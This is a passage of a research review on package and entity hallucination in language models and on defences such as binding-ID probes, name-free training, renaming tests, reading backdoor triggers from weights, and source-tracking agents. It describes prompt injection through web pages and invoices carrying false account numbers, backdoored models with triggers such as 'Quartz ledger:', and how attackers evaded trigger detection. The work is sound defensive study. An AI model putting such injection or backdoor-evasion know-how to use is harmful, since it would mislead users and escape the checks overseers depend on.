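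Smaller models invent names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found average rates of 38% to 48% for the smaller models in three open families, and 18% to 28% for the larger ones.

There is some evidence that the risk is real. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test in which Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems may account for many of them. In Churilov's study, 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

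Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages, and these agents should make far fewer of these errors. The five models tested are also no longer the newest.

### When someone else supplies the name

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls these natural hallucinations and distinguishes them from induced ones, in which the user asks for a package that does not exist. Induced hallucinations are closer to accommodation, since the model goes along with a user who assumes the package exists.

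Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models programming requests that nobody could fulfil. When the request misspelled a real package's name, the models responded correctly 86% of the time. When it used a well-formed name for a package that had never existed, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. Quietly correcting a misspelling counted as a correct response, so the 86% figure doesn't show that the models were suspicious of misspelled names. A model can correct a misspelling because it is close to a name the model knows, but it has nothing to correct an invented name to.

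Larger models made fewer errors, but size helped less with made-up names than with impossible requests. For made-up packages and software features, the error rate fell from 88% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 61% in those with 80 billion or more. For requests that were impossible in theory, such as an algorithm that breaks a proven limit, it fell from 84% to 32%. A model can work out that an algorithm is impossible, but it needs stored information or a lookup to tell whether someone has published a package under a certain name.

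Models do much better when someone asks directly whether a thing exists. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an unmodified model gave made-up things such as minerals, rivers and companies an average 0.8% probability of being real, against 94.6% for matching real ones. Training on a single false fact narrowed this gap from 94 to 62 percentage points on average, almost entirely because the models rated made-up things as more likely to be real.

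*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) compared questions that ask whether something exists with questions that presuppose it does. It used more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", built by recombining parts of real ones. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters wrongly treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to the presupposition. But the models did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about dates and places, which presuppose existence just as much. Part of the effect may be that models can work out a plausible meaning from familiar words, which would resemble how half-familiar names can lead them to invent answers.

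### Made-up diseases and people

Medicine provides the best-documented tests. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or condition. One was a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Six models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt warning them to be careful lowered the average from 66% to 44%.

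Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, went further and invented an eye condition called "bixonimania". In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she mentioned it in blogs and in preprints by a fictitious researcher at a fictitious university. One of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots still began suggesting the disease to users who described sore, pink eyelids and long hours at a screen, though only after ruling out more common causes. A journal article then cited it as a real condition.

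In this case, the name was the result of the attack and not its trigger, since users typed only their symptoms. It is unclear whether the chatbots learned the name in training or found it through a web search. The disease would have persisted in their weights only if they learned it in training.

Researchers have studied made-up people much less. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something fictitious. Only two of those involved a made-up person, too few to compare with the products and concepts in the rest. The study's overall hallucination rate, 89.8% of answers, is also a poor measure of how often the models accepted fictitious things, because most of the hallucinations were citations the researchers could not verify.

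None of these tests compared a made-up name with a description of the same made-up thing. The name matters for packages, because the registry needs an exact string, but a page describing an eye disease without naming it might mislead a model as much as one that names it.

### Is a speaker a discourse referent?

A speaker in a chat is a discourse referent in the sense that later text can refer back to "the user" or to "what I asked you earlier", even though no phrase like "a user" introduced them. Karttunen's device also had to record whose view each entry belongs to. One could therefore treat each message as an attribute of its sender, and a prompt injection as a binding error that links a command to the wrong sender.

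The role probe readings hardly changed when Ye and colleagues removed the labels, which suggests a simpler explanation than a binding error. The model may just be recognising a kind of text, as someone can tell that a sentence sounds like a doctor without linking it to any particular doctor. Roles are also kinds rather than individuals, since two web pages by different authors are both tool output. A group chat between Ann and Ben could separate the two explanations. If a message imitated Ann's style, a binding error would make the model attribute it to Ann, while a model that only recognised kinds of text would take it for a user's message without linking it to either of them.

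The structural cue looks more like binding. In the small transformer that Edelman and colleagues designed, the first layer marks role labels that follow the start of a message, and the second retrieves the latest of these labels. This resembles the lookback mechanism, but it is weak evidence because transformers use two-step lookups for many purposes. *Slot Machines* found similarities in how Qwen3 32B encodes speakers and fictional characters, which is another hint, but they concern facts about a speaker, not the link between a message and its sender.

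An experimenter could use Feng and Steinhardt's method to test whether a model tracks speakers with the same mechanism that links people to their attributes. The experimenter would take the difference between two people's binding IDs and add it to the vectors of a message in a conversation. If speakers have the same kind of ID, the model should attribute the message to the other speaker, and making the matching change at the speakers' labels should restore the right answer. The experimenter could also switch off the attention heads that link people to their attributes. Suppose the model could then no longer tell who sent which message, but still did well on unrelated tasks, and switching off random heads instead did not cause the same failure. This would suggest that tracking speakers and linking people to attributes rely on at least some of the same heads.

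Neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues made this comparison with entity binding. If the mechanism is shared, it should also affect ordinary mistakes. Lookup by order becomes less precise in the middle of a long list, so in a chat with many participants, models should most often misattribute the messages of those who joined in the middle, and should confuse them with people who joined at about the same time. The only effect of position that Ye and colleagues report is different. Their probes recognised text less as part of the system prompt the later it came in the conversation, with no recovery towards the end.

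## Defences that follow, and what each costs

To catch a false answer about someone in the text, a monitor would have to read the model's entries for who is in the text and which facts go with whom, not just who is speaking.

### Reading who is bound to what

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a monitor of this kind on top of binding IDs. It turns a model's internal states into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), in three steps:

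1. Linear probes examine the vector at each token and report whether it stands for a name, country, occupation or food on a fixed list.
2. For each country, occupation and food, a score measures how well its binding ID matches the ID of each name.
3. The software pairs it with the name that matches best.

The score in the second step depends on knowing which part of a vector holds the ID. To find out, the researchers took texts about two people in two countries and moved both IDs to the midpoint between them. The model could then only guess who lived where. They considered small changes x to the names' vectors and y to the countries' vectors, and calculated how the two together affected the answers:

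F(x, y) = average probability of the right country

H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

F is 0.5 when the model performs at chance, and rises if x and y work as a matching pair of IDs. The matrix H therefore shows which directions in the names' vectors match which directions in the countries' vectors. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap two people's IDs.

The researchers tested the probes on Tulu 2 13B, using texts that gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Each score is the number of facts that appear in both the extracted set and the true set, divided by the number that appear in either. With six facts, one wrong pairing gives a score of 0.71, and assigning the right words to the two people at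 random gives about 0.33.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with an injected instruction to answer with the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, with a backdoor that makes the model answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the model's answers were wrong, but its internal states still held most of the right links. However, the probes got all six facts right for only 55% of the short stories and 9% of the Spanish texts after the backdoor.

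A third test, for gender bias, used texts that stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the probes and the model's answers were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probes were less affected. Some of the bias must therefore enter when the model links the facts, and a monitor that reads those links cannot correct that part.

The monitor can only detect when a model's answer differs from the text it read. The injected instruction is an easy case because the instruction was to misreport a correct text. If a web page gives a false account number for Acme, accurate probes will recover the false number, and the monitor won't reveal the error.

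The probes also detect only the words on their lists, which had 14 to 60 entries each, so they would miss an invented company. They assign the relation by the type of word, so any country counts as the place where someone lives. The grid that Dai and colleagues found might help separate a birthplace from a current home. When a text mentioned three people, the matching score no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

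Feng and colleagues also plotted the matching scores for texts that refer to the same person more than once, and found that the mentions shared binding vectors. This is some evidence that a binding ID can follow a person from one mention to the next, as a discourse referent does.

### When there is no table to read

Propositional probes read facts at the words that state them. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and later that she has moved to Peru, the probes may return both countries with no indication of which is current. Reading the vector at the end of the text instead would not solve this, because *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that this vector held little about any box except the one in the question. Cancelling a remove tag cannot replace a monitor either, because the experimenter has to know already which object is wrongly missing.

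A monitor could get around this by asking the model a question of its own, so that the model assembles the answer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies monitors that do something similar to detect malicious requests. The software copies the model's stored states, adds an instruction after the user's message in the copy, reads the resulting vector with a probe and discards the copy. This leaves the main conversation unchanged, and the model does not have to process the earlier text again.

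A monitor could track entities by adding text such as "Alice now lives in" and reading the result. But it would need a separate prompt for each fact, so its designer would have to know in advance which facts matter. The result would also show what the model infers when prompted, which may differ from what it uses when it acts later.

Probes also raise false alarms. Anthropic already runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). A typical system uses such a probe as a fast first filter and sends whatever it flags to a slower check. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other moments in attacked conversations, so a probe can learn to recognise an injection by its position, length or formatting. Probes trained this way flagged most harmless cases in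 tests on matching conversations without an attack and on harmless look-alikes.

An entity monitor could learn similar shortcuts. If every false link in its training data involved a company that the text mentioned twice, it might just learn to flag repeated names. Training it on pairs of texts that differ only in who is linked to what would make this less likely.

### Training on text without names

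Developers could instead prevent a model from learning much about names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes models trained on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and products with placeholders such as PERSON184, but left numbers and dates unchanged. A name kept the same placeholder only within a document, so a model could follow someone through one text but not collect facts about them from many. When someone uses the model, the software also replaces the names in the question and any accompanying text, then restores them in the answer.

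The researchers trained matched pairs of models with and without names. The table shows one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Test | With names | Without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling facts, no text supplied (LAMA) | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| The same benchmark with supporting text | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
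| Detecting unsupported answers (HaluBench) | 64.3 | 74.7 |

The models trained without names recalled almost no facts but made better use of evidence. In a larger run with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the model's score on one set of questions rose from 35.7 to 44.9, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 11% to 19%. The models are very small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one further on every benchmark before testing it.

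The gain may depend on having a consistent label for each thing in a document, since hiding the real names does not seem to explain all of it. Replacing names with random names of the same type gave a score of only 38.1 on the retrieval questions. Random replacement breaks the link between two mentions of the same person, whereas placeholders preserve it.

The software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names, based on a sample of 50 documents. The researchers think these were mostly rare names, which would explain why the models still recalled so little. The gap is more serious when the software is used to defend against attackers, because they can invent names, and newly invented names are the rarest kind.

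The software also matches names rather than people, so it usually gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders even though they are the same person. It would presumably give two people called Julia the same placeholder.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this training protects against planted attitudes. A model that never receives the string "Joe Biden" cannot respond to it, but would still receive "the president who took office in 2021". Developers would also have to train a model from scratch, because further training of an ordinary model on text without names reduced its recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model trained without most of the names.

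Removing stored knowledge also removes some protection, because the model then has no knowledge of its own to check a web page that puts the Space Needle in Tacoma. In the closest test of this, the researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.5% for the model with names and from 92.0% to 82.6% for the model without them. The model without names did better, but the test did not single out false claims about famous things, where an ordinary model's knowledge should help most.

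### Renaming as a test

Renaming can also reveal whether an ordinary model's answer depends on a name. The tester runs the same request twice, the second time with every name consistently replaced. If the task depends only on the text, the two answers should match apart from the names:

answer(renamed text) = renamed version of answer(original text)

Suppose a web page says that Acme charges 40 dollars and delivers in three days, while Brill charges 45 dollars and delivers in five. The user asks which supplier is cheaper and faster. If a tester replaces "Acme" with "Veltrin" on the page, the answer should name Veltrin and otherwise stay the same. A model that picks Acme but not Veltrin must be using something it associates with one of the names, such as a reputation or a planted attitude.

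If the page says the Space Needle is in Tacoma and the user asks whether that is right, the model should say it is in Seattle. If the tester changes the tower's name to "Quask Tower", the model should say it cannot confirm the location, and "No, it is in Seattle" would be a mistake. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether the task calls for knowledge about the thing named.

Even without an attack, replacing a name will change some answers that should stay the same. The models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did slightly worse on texts with invented names and altered numbers, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of manipulation. Using several replacement names and running the same test on a trusted model would give a better baseline.

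In the reverse test in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, models trained on placeholders received text with real names. Their claim-checking score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, while their scores on three tests of everyday reasoning each changed by less than two points.

The test cannot detect attacks that don't depend on the name. If a model treats a web page's command as the user's, it will probably follow the command whichever company is mentioned. Similarly, a false account number for Acme stays attached to the company when the test renames it Veltrin. The test at least doubles the computation, and the renaming has to cover nicknames, email addresses and web addresses, which may otherwise reveal the original name.

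### Reading a trigger from the weights

A user who downloads a model fine-tuned by someone else may want to check it for a backdoor without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read the trigger from the model's parameters. In a typical test, the model answered questions about capital cities correctly but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:".

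The method needs the original model and about six harmless versions that someone has trained further. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's to get the change, ΔW, in the matrices that read each token in the early layers. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

salience(k) = average length of ΔW · x(k)

z(k) = (salience(k) − mean for harmless models) / standard deviation for harmless models

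Here x(k) is token k's vector as it enters the layer, measured in the trusted original model. The second line is essential because further training tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever its purpose. The salience scores of two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. The method reports the token with the highest z in any layer it examines, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

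The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. Unlike the detectors in ToxScreen, it needs neither a list of candidates nor information about the planted behaviour. But the largest model had only about half a billion parameters, and the attacker had put the trigger in an eighth of the training examples.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. An attacker who kept the backdoor out of the early layers and disguised the unused ones escaped detection in all 16 models. An attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's score low escaped detection in all eight models tested, and this did not affect the backdoor's success or the model's ordinary accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer of each of these eight models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, probably along with more false leads.

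Finding the trigger does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The method scores one token at a time, so it probably could not identify an entity with no fixed string. In a model with a planted dislike of Elon Musk, "Musk" or "Tesla" might stand out. But a description such as "the president who took office in 2021" identifies someone only through several tokens together. If an attacker used many descriptions with no word in common, no single token would have to stand out.

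Other triggers without a fixed phrase pose the same problem. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the trigger is a writing style full of youth slang. The method might report one slang word, but an auditor would still have to work out that the whole style was the trigger. The method also leaves out numbers, so it would never report a year such as 1984. A harmless model trained on articles about electric cars might also give "Tesla" a high score, so an unusual token can only be a starting point for an investigation.

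### Tracking sources in ordinary code

The software around a model can also keep its own record of where each piece of information came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how CaMeL (2025) does this with two models. One model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never reads web pages or emails. The other reads the pages and emails, but can only return values, such as a date or an address. Every value carries a label recording its origin and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks the labels before any tool runs.

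*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example of why a safe plan is not enough. On Monday, an agent saves the details of an Acme invoice in which an attacker has put the wrong account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent can choose the right invoice and the right tool and still pay the attacker.

The SPA system stores the invoice with a label marking it as untrusted. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the invoice and refers to it by an identifier. The software retrieves the contents with their original label and blocks any payment that uses an untrusted account number. This is closer to Heim's card file than anything researchers have found inside a model, because each item has one record and the link to that record does not depend on the model's memory of Acme.

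Both systems plan before reading untrusted text, and both check the labels. The table shows how adding the label checks changes results on AgentDojo. The CaMeL figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues on banking tasks.

| System | Tasks completed, without checks → with checks | Attacks that succeeded, without checks → with checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% → 37.5% | 0.4% → 0% |
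| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% → 37.5% | 1.0% → 0% |
| SPA, single requests | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% → 35.3% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

The checks stopped almost half of the tasks that the systems could otherwise complete. Many legitimate tasks need untrusted data. For example, paying a genuine invoice also means using an account number from outside. The banking tests had only 16 different tasks, so the exact figures for CaMeL are uncertain. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar system whose number of completed tasks fell from 15 to 8, out of 21, in another part of the benchmark.

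The checks appear to add very little because they are rarely necessary in the benchmark. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. Planning first generally blocks those attacks without any labels. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack hardly tests delayed manipulation. When they let the planning model see the stored contents, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Labels matter most against attacks like the wrong account number, and these results provide little evidence of how often that attack would work without them.

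Garby and colleagues recovered the lost usefulness by letting a plan mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable. Their agent did about as well as CaMeL without its checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The attacks succeeded because labels record where data came from, but not whether it is genuine. Without the option to accept untrusted data, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer carry out the same request with a genuine file.

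The tracking code can have errors too. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, and CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to prevent such leaks, and wrote a computer-checked proof of its main security guarantees.

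### Checking names against a registry

For the Acme invoice, the software could look up Acme in the user's own list of suppliers and pay the account recorded there. This would stop the attack without blocking every payment based on an invoice, as long as the attacker cannot edit the list. If a user asks the agent to email Alex and the address book has two people with that name, the software can ask which one.

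Checking that a package name exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it. A list of approved packages is safer, but it has to be kept up to date and will sometimes block a legitimate new package. Exact lookup also fails for contacts when the user says "Bo" and the address book lists "Robert Hale".

Looser matching caused most runs to fail in one version of SPA. In this version, the planning model is not shown which tools are available, because malicious tool names or descriptions could mislead it. It describes the tools it needs, and the software looks for installed tools with similar descriptions and stops if it finds none. About 75% of runs stopped at this point. Even without label checks, the agent completed only 14.1% of its tasks, compared with 53.0% when the planning model was shown the tools. Looking up an exact package or account name is much simpler, so it should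 fail less often.

### Which kind of persistence each defence addresses

The defences act on different places where a name or a false fact can survive, so they are not direct substitutes for one another.

| Defence | Persistence addressed | What it can do | Main cost or gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propositional probes | In context | Show that an answer departs from the text | Fixed word lists; cannot tell that the text is false |
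| Training without names | In weights | Prevent most stored associations with names | Loss of factual knowledge; training from scratch |
| Renaming test | Mainly in weights | Show that an answer depends on a name | Repeated runs; misses false facts and mistaken speakers |
| Reading triggers from weights | In weights | Suggest a word that sets off a backdoor | Attackers can evade it; unsuited to targets without a fixed string |
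| Source tracking | In context and external memory | Block actions that rely on untrusted data | Nearly half of otherwise completed tasks |
| Registry check | None directly; acts just before an action | Replace a name with a verified identifier | Depends on a complete and trustworthy list |
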